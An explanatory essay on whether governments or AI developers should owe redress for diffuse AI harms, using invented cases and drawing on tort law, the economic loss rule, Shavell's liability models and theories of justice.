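# Who should owe duties when AI causes diffuse harm: governments or developers

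## What diffuse harm is, and what it means to owe a duty for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause diffuse harm, which is loss spread over so many people, or so hard to trace to one source, that few victims can or will sue. For example, a company might automate its call centres, so that thousands of workers lose wages, or a faulty program might overcharge millions of customers by a few dollars each. People ordinarily get compensation for an injury by suing whoever caused it, so diffuse harm leaves open who, if anyone, should be held responsible.

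The two main answers are that governments owe redress or that AI developers do. Redress means money or help that reaches the person harmed. Governments would provide it through adjustment assistance or social insurance. Adjustment assistance is public income support, retraining or wage top-ups for workers displaced by a named cause. Social insurance is a public scheme that pays people who suffer a listed loss, whoever caused it. Developers would owe redress through legal liability and a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions for the people a product foreseeably puts at risk. Many arrangements combine government and developer duties.

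### The ordinary case: one victim, one injurer

In the economics survey *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) defines liability as the law that determines when accident victims may recover their losses from the injurer. It determines, for example, whether a driver must pay a pedestrian he hits, or a manufacturer must pay a patient who reacts badly to its drug. Under strict liability the injurer pays for any harm he causes, while under negligence he pays only if he took less care than the court's standard requires. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

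A claim under either rule depends on several conditions. The victim must know of the injury, identify the injurer, show that the injurer caused it, and have lost enough to justify the cost of suing. The injurer must be able to pay. After a car crash, most of these conditions are usually met.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed how its search engine ranks pages, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. The student can point to a message, a product and a company. The harm to the outlets is more diffuse, because they share the loss with one another and, less measurably, with their readers, and because it came about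 through the ranking of a great many web pages.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, collective harm is the sum of the harms to the members of a group, and societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as the rule of law. Most diffuse harm is collective in this sense, while damage to shared interests such as press freedom is at the edge of the subject. Damage to the rule of law may be more serious, but there is no obvious person to compensate, and Smuha proposes other kinds of remedies for it (public oversight, monitoring, and rights for any citizen to challenge official decisions).

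### Four reasons a harm can be diffuse

People call a harm diffuse for at least four reasons, which they often fail to distinguish: markets pass the loss on, each loss is small, nobody can identify the victims, or the total is more than any firm can pay. The four cases below separate these reasons. The cases and their figures are invented.

In case A, a model that works well replaces 20,000 call-centre workers, who lose $30,000 each, or $600 million in total. The workers know who they are, and $30,000 is enough to justify a lawsuit. The difficulty is that they lost the money because the model did its job, employers bought it, and demand for call-centre labour fell. Economists distinguish this kind of market loss, which reaches people through prices, wages or competition, from injury or damage. An early paper on the problem, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), pointed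 out that the people who benefit from automation may be quite distinct from the people it displaces. Displaced workers seldom go to court. When Yu and Hutson (2026) sorted 559 US federal court opinions in disputes involving AI for *Visible to the Court*, they began with a category for labour displacement but dropped it because they found too few cases.

Case B involves a clear wrong. A faulty AI agent, a program that takes actions such as purchases on its user's behalf, wrongly charges 2 million users $40 each. The losses total $80 million, and each user can prove their share with a bank statement, but hardly anyone will sue for $40. Smuha calls this the threshold problem, where the loss is too small relative to the cost of challenging it. The standard remedy in the United States is the class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. Yu and Hutson count 37 of these in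 their sample, most of them under consumer protection statutes. They also note two obstacles that can stop a class action. Companies write mandatory arbitration into their contracts, which takes disputes away from the courts, and judges may refuse to certify a class whose members' injuries differ too much. The second obstacle should be minor in case B because every user lost the same sum in the same way.

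In case C, a serious injury used to occur 1,000 times a year. After a chatbot comes into wide use, it occurs 1,100 times, and nobody can tell which 100 are extra. The rise is real, but any given victim can show only a 1 in 11 chance that the chatbot caused the injury. Smuha calls the wider difficulty the knowledge gap problem. People often fail to notice that an AI system has harmed them, and those who do notice struggle to prove the causal link. In case C, even if the developer disclosed everything it knew, that might not help, because the missing fact is about the individual patient.

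In Case D, the catastrophe, AI agents disable hospitals and payment systems, causing $40 billion of loss, and the developer has $5 billion. Even if every victim sued and won, they would recover at most 12.5 cents on the dollar. The 2019 cooperation paper had already warned of harms too large for a company or an insurer to cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of the evidence up to December 2025, describes one way such a loss could arise. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a single fault can spread through all of them at once.

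Real events won't fit these four cases so neatly. In a payment failure on the scale of case D, millions of people would also lose small sums, and shops would lose sales. The four are still worth separating because a remedy for one can be useless for another. Pooling small claims doesn't help a call-centre worker whose loss is large enough to sue over but who has no recognised wrong to base a claim on. Case C would be just as hard even if the developer had a trillion dollars.

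### Developers, deployers and governments

A developer is the firm that builds and releases an AI model, and a deployer is whoever uses it. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, makes nearly the same distinction in *Article 3*. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot is therefore a deployer, and the customer who types into it is not.

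Government here means public authority at any level. The Act's definitions expressly allow a public authority to be a provider or a deployer, and governments do deploy such systems. One of the disputes in Yu and Hutson's sample concerns MiDAS, software that flagged possibly fraudulent unemployment claims in Michigan. "The government should pay" can therefore mean that a government owes money because its own system did the damage, like any other deployer, or that it owes money to people harmed by somebody else's system. The dispute between governments and developers is about the second meaning.

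### What is known about tracing and responsibility

Bengio and colleagues report that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. They say tracing is hard with AI because researchers often cannot explain how a particular input led to a particular output, companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is shared among model developers, the builders of applications on top of the models, deployers and users. AI companies are already subject to tort, contract and criminal law, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules can deal adequately with AI harms.

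Tracing an injury to an AI system is a separate step from locating the fault behind it. The first step fails in case C. In case B it is trivial, but the fault is hard to locate because it might lie in the model, in the shopping application that another firm built around it, or in the way a retailer connected the application to its payment system. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and Smuha finds it at three levels: among the components of a system, among the people inside the organisation that uses it, and across the network of organisations that do so. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal frameworks built on traceable causal chains and identifiable human agency are increasingly ill-equipped for AI. The problem can arise even when no component is faulty. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns about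 many design decisions, each of them lawful, whose combined effect on users is difficult to attribute to any single actor.

Records that might help are sparse. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the largest general-purpose models, to report serious incidents, while New York's RAISE Act will from 2027 cover only a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. A series of $40 overcharges would very probably go unreported under the New York law. As of May 2026, the great majority of AI deployments worldwide fell outside any reporting framework.

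Companies' own disclosures have a similar gap. In their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, companies must list risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, to democratic processes and to the distribution of power. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that social system harms fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account, and a harm that will never cost the company anything is not a risk to its investors. This description is close to the definition of diffuse harm. But social system harms are mostly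 societal harm in Smuha's sense, so the 2% coverage figure should not be read as a measurement for lost wages or small overcharges.

Only 38 of the 559 court opinions in Yu and Hutson's sample concern negligence, distress or comparable injury, compared with 135 on intellectual property and 217 on the use of AI in litigation itself. They conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Their sample excludes settlements and US state courts, where most ordinary injury claims begin, so it probably understates how often people sue over such injuries.

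### Preventing, compensating and funding

Owing a duty for a harm can mean having to prevent it, compensate the people who suffer it, or fund the compensation. Different people can owe each of these duties. In a car accident, for example, the driver must drive carefully, the driver's insurer pays the injured pedestrian, and all the insurer's customers fund the payment through their premiums.

Liability in its simplest form puts all three duties on the injurer, while social insurance divides them. Stantcheva (2017), in *Lecture 9*, defines social insurance as government intervention in the provision of insurance against adverse events, such as health, disability and unemployment insurance. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on public finance, payments are triggered by what happens to a person, not by what the person earns. Government has the duty to compensate, workers supply much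 of the money through payroll contributions, and no one need have a duty to prevent the loss.

Injurers can also pay without victims being compensated. Shavell shows that both sides would have the right incentives if injurers paid the state for the harm they cause and victims bore their own losses. In case C, a developer could therefore owe a duty to test the chatbot and correct it, a public fund could pay all 1,100 injured people without determining which of them were extra, and the developer could reimburse the fund for 100 of them.

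A duty to compensate is of little use if nobody can enforce it or carry it out. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sets two conditions for redress in AI supply chains: the necessary parties must agree to the remedy or be compelled to accept it, and the remedy must be possible. In case D, a court could order the developer to pay $40 billion, but the developer would be unable to pay $35 billion of it. Enforcement is a problem with governments too. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish a duty that binds a public agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. Their example is a North Carolina framework that directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right. A statute could similarly promise call-centre workers retraining but give them no claim if the money ran out.

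### Deterrence and redress

Any allocation of these duties should make AI development safer and reliably compensate the people who are hurt. Considering both goals is fairly recent. According to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, before Guido Calabresi and Ronald Coase wrote on the subject in the early 1960s, people thought the only relevant economic question was how best to compensate accident victims. Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treats avoiding accidents and spreading their cost as separate goals.

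Deterrence is the effect of an expected cost on how carefully, and how much, a firm carries on a risky activity. Shavell gives the part about care a simple form. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h,

the cost of precaution plus the expected harm. A firm that must pay h whenever it causes an accident faces exactly this sum, so it chooses that level of care out of self-interest. Diffuse harm breaks the match. If only one user in a hundred claims a refund in case B, the developer's bill is $800,000 instead of $80 million, and precautions that would be worth their cost to society no longer pay for the firm.

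Redress has four parts: coverage (the share of victims who receive anything), amount, speed and certainty. If only one victim in a hundred claims in case B, each claimant may receive the full $40, but coverage is 1%. Deterrence and redress can also give opposite results. An $80 million fine paid into the treasury would deter the developer but leave 2 million people uncompensated, while a refund from general taxation would compensate all of them at no cost to the developer.

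That refund also raises the problem of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A developer that expects the public to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Victims may also take less care. In Shavell's model, a victim certain of full compensation takes none. How much this matters depends on what victims can do to avoid or reduce the harm. The hospitals in case D could keep backup systems, and chatbot users in case C could check the advice they get. Someone facing a serious injury that money cannot fully repair, however, has reason to be careful whatever the compensation. The workers in case A could do very little to avoid being replaced, but they have some control over how soon they take another job.

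## Which scattered losses count as wrongs

A common argument is that developers owe compensation because they caused the loss and profit from it. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI safety researchers to prioritize the future of work, makes a similar argument. It describes generative AI as extractive and recommends support for displaced workers and royalties for creators. The royalties are easier to justify than the support, because workers do not own their jobs the way creators own their works.

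The argument has three premises: developers caused the loss, they profit from the activity that caused it, and anyone who causes a loss through an activity they profit from must compensate whoever bears the loss.

### Cause and profit

In case A, the developer caused the call-centre workers' $600 million loss in the sense that the workers would have kept their wages if the model had never existed. But employers also caused it by buying the model, as did customers by choosing the firms with lower prices. If two developers had sold equally good models, the workers would have lost their jobs even if only one had entered the market, so neither model would have been necessary for the loss.

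The developer in case A clearly profits, but the developer in case B may not profit at all. The $80 million from the wrongful $40 charges goes to the shops, and the developer may lose customers. The users still have a much better claim than the workers. Profit isn't necessary for owing compensation, since a careless driver who hits a pedestrian gains nothing and still has to pay.

Causing a loss and profiting from it aren't enough to create a duty either. A new bakery with cheaper bread profits by taking customers from an older one, but hardly anyone thinks it owes the older bakery money. An English court reached the same conclusion in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees. The argument also needs a wrong, meaning an infringement of something the victim was entitled to. The users in case B were entitled to keep their $40,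 but the call-centre workers weren't generally entitled to have employers keep buying their labour.

Particular laws can create such an entitlement. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI but employees remain anxious* (Pak, 2026) reports that a Guangzhou court ruled in favour of a graphic designer whose employer had replaced them with AI, and that courts in several other Chinese cities have ruled similarly. *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (The Star, 2026) quotes a Hangzhou court, which accepted that employers may adopt new technology but said they should also take account of workers' legitimate rights. These workers won because their employers owed them duties under labour law, and the company that built the AI was not their employer.

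### Market loss and injury

When a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, no one gains what the pedestrian loses. When a machine takes over a job, much of the worker's lost wages goes to employers as savings or to customers as lower prices. This is why economists separate market loss from injury or damage. Shavell (2011), in *Should BP Be Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium*, makes the same point about profits. If one firm has to stop work, its customers may go to a second firm, whose extra business offsets part of the loss to society.

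Some of the loss in case A has no offsetting gain. A worker who spends four months looking for a job produces nothing in that time, and skills that no other employer wants lose their value for good. The $600 million therefore accurately measures the workers' losses but is probably more than society loses.

But the shops in case B also gain much of what the users lose, just as a thief gains what the victim loses, so offsetting gains can't be the whole explanation. The difference is that taking $40 from an account requires permission, whereas anyone may offer an employer a cheaper way to answer calls.

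### The economic loss rule

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, also distinguishes between kinds of loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, but that the duties covering other kinds of harm are more limited. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* says it has been so hard to sue software developers because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world.

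Pure economic loss is money that someone loses without any injury or damage. Courts usually refuse claims for it, even when the defendant was careless. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule, although it is a group of related rules with somewhat different reasons behind them.

A lawsuit over a gas leak near Los Angeles shows how strict the rule can be. The leak began in October 2015 and lasted about four months, and some 15,000 people moved out of the area. Enrolment at a martial arts school collapsed, and a building contractor lost a quarter of his trade. Local businesses that had lost their customers sued the gas company for their lost income. The trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning, as in Shavell's model of care, that companies take too few precautions unless they face the full cost of accidents, but the California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

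In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) explained for the court that physical injuries from an accident are limited in number, but economic losses spread from one person to the next. If the martial arts school can claim, so might its landlord, its suppliers and the shops where its instructors spend their wages, because they have lost money too. Asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the loss doesn't solve the problem, because judges with hindsight "can foresee forever". Courts would have to draw arbitrary lines, and the threat of unlimited claims might discourage useful activities.

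Horvitz & Levy (2019), a law firm that filed a brief in the case, noted that the court called its own rule "least-worst". Nockleby (2020), in *When Losses Are Too Big*, criticised the decision and proposed a different approach for environmental disasters. New Jersey's highest court had adopted a more generous rule in the 1980s, allowing an airline to claim for business it lost during a chemical spill, but almost no other US state followed.

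The opinion also mentions a 1975 California case that is closer to case A. Factory workers unsuccessfully sued a railroad for lost wages, alleging that its negligence had caused an explosion that destroyed their workplace. The California Supreme Court later said that this decision went too far if it meant nobody could ever recover such losses, but the general rule survived. The call-centre workers have a weaker claim than the factory workers because nobody in case A was careless and there was no explosion.

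Courts and legislatures have made several exceptions:

- **Special relationships.** A California contractor took too long to renovate a building, and the restaurant operator who rented the space recovered the income it lost, even though it was the landlord who had hired the contractor. The work was intended to benefit the restaurant.
- **Natural resources.** According to Risk Management's *The Legal Recourse in a Sea of Oil* (2010), a federal appeals court in 1974 allowed commercial fishermen to sue over an oil spill that killed fish. About twelve years later another refused marina owners and boat-rental firms who had lost business to a pesticide spill.
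- **Statutes.** The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes polluters strictly liable for some purely economic losses. Under it, the owner of a drilling platform recovered profits it lost when the government closed the undamaged platform to investigate a ship's spill.
- **Fraud.** The American Law Institute (2020), which publishes influential summaries of US case law, treats fraud as a separate ground for recovering economic loss.

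The losses in case B are purely economic too, but the rule is much less of an obstacle there. Cuéllar's opinion places losses from transactions that go wrong mainly under contract, warranty and fraud law, and users who bought the agent from its developer could rely on their contract. Users who bought it through another firm's shopping application would have to argue that, like the restaurant operator, they were the people the work was meant to benefit. That argument might fail, because earlier in 2019 the same court refused to let an employee sue a payroll company for negligently miscalculating wages when the employee could still claim them from the employer. The users might similarly have to claim from the application's owner or the shops. Proposals to widen negligence to economic injury would make it easier to hold the developer liable.

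### The BP drilling moratorium

The economic loss rule exists partly for the convenience of courts. In his paper on BP, Shavell gives a different reason for refusing some claims, which would apply even if courts could measure every loss perfectly.

In 2010 an explosion on a drilling platform that BP had leased led to the largest oil spill in US history. The government then suspended new deepwater drilling for several months. One economist estimated that this would cost the Gulf states $2.1 billion, including $500 million in wages. The White House press secretary said that BP should pay the rig workers' lost wages because its accident had caused the moratorium. BP put $100 million into a fund for them but insisted that the payment was voluntary.

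Shavell accepts that BP caused the moratorium but denies that BP should pay for it. In his example, an accident at one oil well does $100 million of direct harm. It also reveals a danger at a second well, where expected harm over the next six months is $20 million. Closing the second well until it is safe costs $5 million, of which $3 million is lost profits and wages. The closure saves society $15 million, so the accident's net cost is $85 million. Ordinary damages of $100 million are already too high, and adding the lost profits and wages would raise them to $103 million. Firms that expect to pay more than the harm they cause will spend too much on precautions or abandon worthwhile activities.

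The same reasoning applies to case A as long as the automation is beneficial overall. Suppose the model produces gains of $900 million: $450 million for customers, $300 million for employers and $150 million for the developer. If the developer had to pay for the workers' full $600 million in losses, it would owe four times what it gained. Unless it could recover the difference through higher prices, it would keep the model off the market, and society would forgo a net gain of $300 million.

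Shavell also considers a moratorium that does more harm than good. He argues that BP still shouldn't pay, because the government made the decision and would be more tempted to make bad ones if BP's money kept the people harmed from objecting. In case A, the employers decide whether to replace their workers. If they automated too much, Shavell's concern with the decision-maker's incentives would be a reason to charge them before charging the developer.

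His argument is mainly about deterrence. On compensation, he cites a 2003 survey that found victims receive only 46 cents of every dollar defendants pay, and concludes that tort law is too expensive to use for compensation alone. That is a reason to compensate displaced workers in some other way, but it doesn't show that they should go uncompensated.

### Winners who could compensate losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. On the figures above, Case A passes because the winners could pay the losers $600 million and keep $300 million. Kaldor's own example was the repeal of Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which reduced landlords' incomes. He thought economists had no special authority to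 say whether the landlords should actually be compensated, because that was a political question.

However, winners seldom compensate losers, and the possibility of compensation doesn't help a call-centre worker pay her rent. Hicks later answered that over a long series of such changes, nearly everyone would probably be better off. This is plausible only if different people lose each time and the gains are widely shared. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, point out that the wealthiest 10% of US households own almost all firm equity, so a typical displaced worker gets very little of the extra profit. She also gains as a customer from cheaper phone calls, but by far less than the $30,000 she loses.

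The test also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, although a dollar probably matters more to the worker than to a large shareholder. It can establish that society should permit the technology and that there is enough money to compensate the people it hurts, but not whether governments or developers should collect that money.

### When displacement is inefficient

All this assumes that the gains from automation exceed the losses. In textbook economics, where markets work smoothly, market loss changes how people share the total but doesn't reduce it. Two models describe how displacement could also reduce the total.

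In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers whose occupation is automated lose income immediately and recover some of it later, as they slowly move into other jobs. They would like to borrow against that later income, but they can borrow only so much. The model also assumes that government transfers can't fully make up for this. Firms automate too quickly because they don't take into account that automation reduces workers' income just when the workers need it most.

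They fitted the model to US data, including occupational wages since 1980. The best policy raises the half-life of automation (the time it takes to get halfway) from 16 to 22 years. The government does this with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The welfare of workers in automated occupations rises by 0.80%, measured as an equivalent change in consumption. Other existing workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, while social welfare rises by 0.20%. These effects are modest, and the model covers much slower automation than AI may bring. To help workers in automated occupations as much through wage supplements, the government would have to give them about $20,000 each on average.

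Beraja and Zorzi would have no reason to tax automation if the government could remove the borrowing problem with transfers. Their argument for charging firms therefore depends partly on governments being unable to provide enough redress.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, look instead at what displaced workers stop buying. In their model, N identical firms sell in the same market. Automating a task saves a firm an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A displaced worker has less to spend, so the firms together lose sales worth ℓ for each automated task. The firm that automates bears only 1/N of this, and its rivals bear the rest. It therefore automates a share of its tasks equal to

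(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k.

In the paper's example, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. With the wage and k both set at 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. They all know this, but a firm that holds back loses the savings and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs, so both workers and owners end up worse off.

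A tax equal to the sales that rivals lose, ℓ(1 − 1/N), corrects the problem. In the example, the tax is 30% of the wage for each automated task. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't slow automation in this model, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. Retraining and severance pay narrow the gap, since workers who recover more of their income spend more.

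The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the problem disappears, and if they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers suffered large, lasting losses in the past, but acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to detect. Their model has one market and one period, and in its basic form the owners spend none of their profits in that market. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers a version in which automation also erodes capabilities. The corrective tax stays the same if all firms automate equally, and the total loss is larger if they don't.

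Neither model implies that displacement wrongs the worker. In the layoff model, firms replace 35% of their workers even at the best level of automation, and the cost each firm ignores falls on rival firms. The models justify slowing automation, which is a matter of deterrence, but they don't determine who should compensate the people it displaces.

### Corrective and distributive justice

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to repair the loss he caused, from distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares benefits and burdens. Jules Coleman, in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), says corrective justice requires people to repair the wrongful losses they are responsible for. Ernest Weinrib, in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), argues that a lawsuit links the defendant and the plaintiff as the doer and the sufferer of the same wrong,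 so any reason for making the defendant pay must also be a reason for paying that plaintiff.

Case B fits this description if the developer was at fault, but Case A does not. The developer's wealth may be a reason to take money from it, but not to give that money to call-centre workers rather than to other people in need. The workers' hardship is a reason to help them, but not to make one company pay for it. Both are considerations of distributive justice, which governments usually address through taxes and public benefits.

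Some economists reject the distinction. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that society should judge legal rules only by their effects on people's well-being. On that view, it makes no difference in itself whether the developer in case B refunds the users or pays a fine while a public fund refunds them. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems, because Coleman accepts that a society can replace accident lawsuits with a general compensation scheme, as New Zealand has done.

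Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) offers another way to think about harms like case A. Her main example is a single mother who is about to become homeless, although her landlord and everyone else she deals with have acted lawfully and even decently. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people following accepted rules together put others in danger of serious deprivation. She argues that everyone who takes part shares responsibility for changing the rules, and that those with more power or privilege can have more to do. On this view, an AI developer would have a substantial responsibility in case A, but it would meet that responsibility by supporting better public institutions and would not owe each worker $30,000.

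A developer could accept this kind of responsibility and then do nothing. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that people who keep neglecting such a responsibility eventually deserve blame. By that standard, a developer that campaigned against any support for displaced workers would be at fault in a way that one merely selling a good product would not.

### Making beneficiaries or polluters pay

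Two simpler principles might make developers pay without proof that they wronged anyone. One is that whoever benefits should pay. In case A the beneficiaries gain $900 million, so raising $600 million would take two-thirds of each one's gain. Customers would pay $300 million, employers $200 million and the developer $100 million. The developer would owe only a sixth of the total, and collecting the customers' half would require something very like a general tax. Workers in other occupations may also benefit, because in Beraja and Zorzi's model automation makes non-automated work more productive. The principle works better in case B, where it applies most directly to the shops, which hold money that belongs to the users.

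The other principle is that the polluter should pay. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted it in 1972 to make polluting firms bear the cost of controlling their pollution. Factories that dump waste in a river damage the property and health of people downstream, who have a recognised claim to be free of that damage. Workers have no similar claim to be free of competition. A rule that charged firms for every market loss would make the new bakery pay the old one. It would also count the losses and ignore the gains, which is the mistake in the $103 million figure.

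The layoff model supports a narrower version, in which employers pay a tax that covers only the part of the loss that makes automation excessive. The tax would not compensate anyone by itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that returning the revenue to employers would leave displaced workers with nothing, and they prefer to spend it on wage insurance and retraining. Their model includes a price for AI but no developers. Charging developers for each automated task would have the same effect as the tax if they passed the full charge on to the employers who buy from them.

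## Whether liability makes developers more careful

Under liability, a firm pays only after it has done harm, whereas a tax on automation applies to every task the firm automates, harmful or not. Economists expect liability to make firms careful because a firm that expects to pay for harm will try to avoid doing so. In case A there was no mistake to avoid, so liability could have protected the call-centre workers' wages only by discouraging the developer from selling the AI system. In cases B, C and D, a more careful developer might have prevented some of the harm.

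### Care and activity

A strictly liable firm pays for both its precautions, x, and the expected harm, p(x)h, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes their sum, which is also the best level for society. A negligence rule can lead to the same level of care if courts set the standard at that level, m. A firm that spends m owes nothing when accidents happen, so it has no reason to spend more. A firm that spends less is liable for all the harm it causes, so its expected total cost is at least m + p(m)h, the lowest possible sum. It does better to spend m and owe nothing.

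Courts need more information to apply negligence than strict liability, as Shavell points out in his survey of accident law. Under strict liability they have to know how much harm the firm caused, while under negligence they also have to know which precautions were worth taking and which ones the firm took. If courts can't observe a precaution, they can't include it in the standard, so negligence gives the firm no reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. At an AI company, it might be how long an engineer spends looking into a strange test result.

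The two rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they permit. Suppose a firm carries on its activity z times and gains b(z) from doing so. Society's net gain is

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

Under strict liability, a firm pays for both its precautions, m per unit of activity, and the expected harm, p(m)h. It therefore stops expanding when one more unit is worth less than m + p(m)h. Under negligence, a careful firm pays only m per unit, so it expands past that point. The excess matters most for activities that remain dangerous even when firms are careful.

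In this model, compensation from general taxation does worst on both care and output. The firm pays nothing for accidents, so it spends nothing on care and expands until another unit would bring it no benefit. A public scheme that charged firms for the injuries they cause, as workers' compensation partly does, would have a different effect.

### Testing the agent in case B

Suppose the developer in case B can spend $20 million a year testing its agent. Without testing, there is a 50% chance each year of the fault that wrongly charges 2 million users $40 each. Testing reduces that chance to 10%. The expected harm falls from $40 million a year to $8 million, so $20 million of testing prevents $32 million of expected harm.

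What the developer itself expects to pay depends on the rule and on how much of their losses the users claim:

| Rule | Share of losses claimed | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | $40 million | $28 million | Yes |
| Negligence | 100% | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | 25% | $10 million | $22 million | No |
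| Negligence | 25% | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability, damages multiplied by four | 25% | $40 million | $28 million | Yes |
| Negligence, damages multiplied by four | 25% | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Tax-funded compensation only | Any | $0 | $20 million | No |

If users claim all their losses, the developer tests under either liability rule. If they claim only a quarter, an untested agent costs the developer $10 million a year in refunds, which is half the price of the tests. Under strict liability, testing starts to pay when users claim 62.5% of their losses, because the tests cost $20 million and would save $32 million in refunds if users claimed everything. Under negligence, testing starts to pay at 50%, because it removes the developer's entire expected liability, which would be $40 million if users claimed everything. The lower threshold comes at the users'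 expense, because a tested agent still fails in one year out of ten and they then get refunds only under strict liability.

The rule can also determine whether the developer sells the agent at all. Suppose the agent is worth $24 million a year before counting the tests and the overcharges, and the developer collects all of this from users who don't foresee the overcharges. With full claims, a strictly liable developer would face costs of $28 million a year and would rightly withdraw the agent. Under negligence, it would test the agent, keep selling it and make $4 million a year, while society would have a net loss of $4 million. With tax-funded compensation alone, it would sell an untested agent and make $24 million, while society would have a net loss of $16 million.

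Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes the effect of missing claims more generally. If q is the probability that a firm will face a suit for harm it has done, the firm minimises

x + p(x)qh

and takes only as much care as would be right for a harm of qh. When users claim a quarter of their losses in case B, the developer treats an $80 million fault as a $20 million one. Shavell gives two reasons why a firm might escape suit, which are that the harm is hard to trace to its source or that it is highly dispersed. Both are forms of diffuse harm.

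The obvious correction is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the share of losses claimed. If a quarter of losses are claimed, the multiplier is four. Each claimant then receives $160, the 500,000 claimants together receive $80 million, and the developer once again has reason to test. Any multiplier above 2.5 would lead a strictly liable developer to test, but only the full multiplier of four also makes it pay for all the harm that testing doesn't prevent.

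However, no one knows in advance what share of users will claim, and the multiplier raises that share, because more people will bother to claim $160 than $40. If half of users claimed, the developer would pay $160 million for $80 million of harm, and it might withdraw a useful agent. The multiplier also does little for redress, since some users get four times their loss and the rest get nothing. If only 1% claimed, the multiplier would have to be 100, and a court would be very unlikely to award $4,000 for a $40 overcharge. A fine on top of ordinary refunds would avoid such windfalls. Discussing how to charge injurers for the legal costs of accidents, Shavell notes that fines also give victims no reason to overspend on lawyers.

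A user's decision not to sue can be sensible for her but bad for society. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does $100 of harm, a lawsuit would cost the victim $200, and a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, so the injurer takes no precaution and the harm occurs every time. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost would fall from $100 to $4. That includes $1 for the precaution and $3 for the rare accident and its lawsuit. The victim ignores this benefit because she decides whether to sue only after the accident.

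A victim may also sue over a harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and the legal costs then do not improve safety. More lawsuits are therefore not always better, even where few people sue.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

If too few people will sue, a government could simply require the tests. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between the two approaches:

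- whether private parties or a public authority know more about the risk
- whether a firm could pay in full for the harm it might do
- whether it might escape suit
- how much each approach costs to administer.

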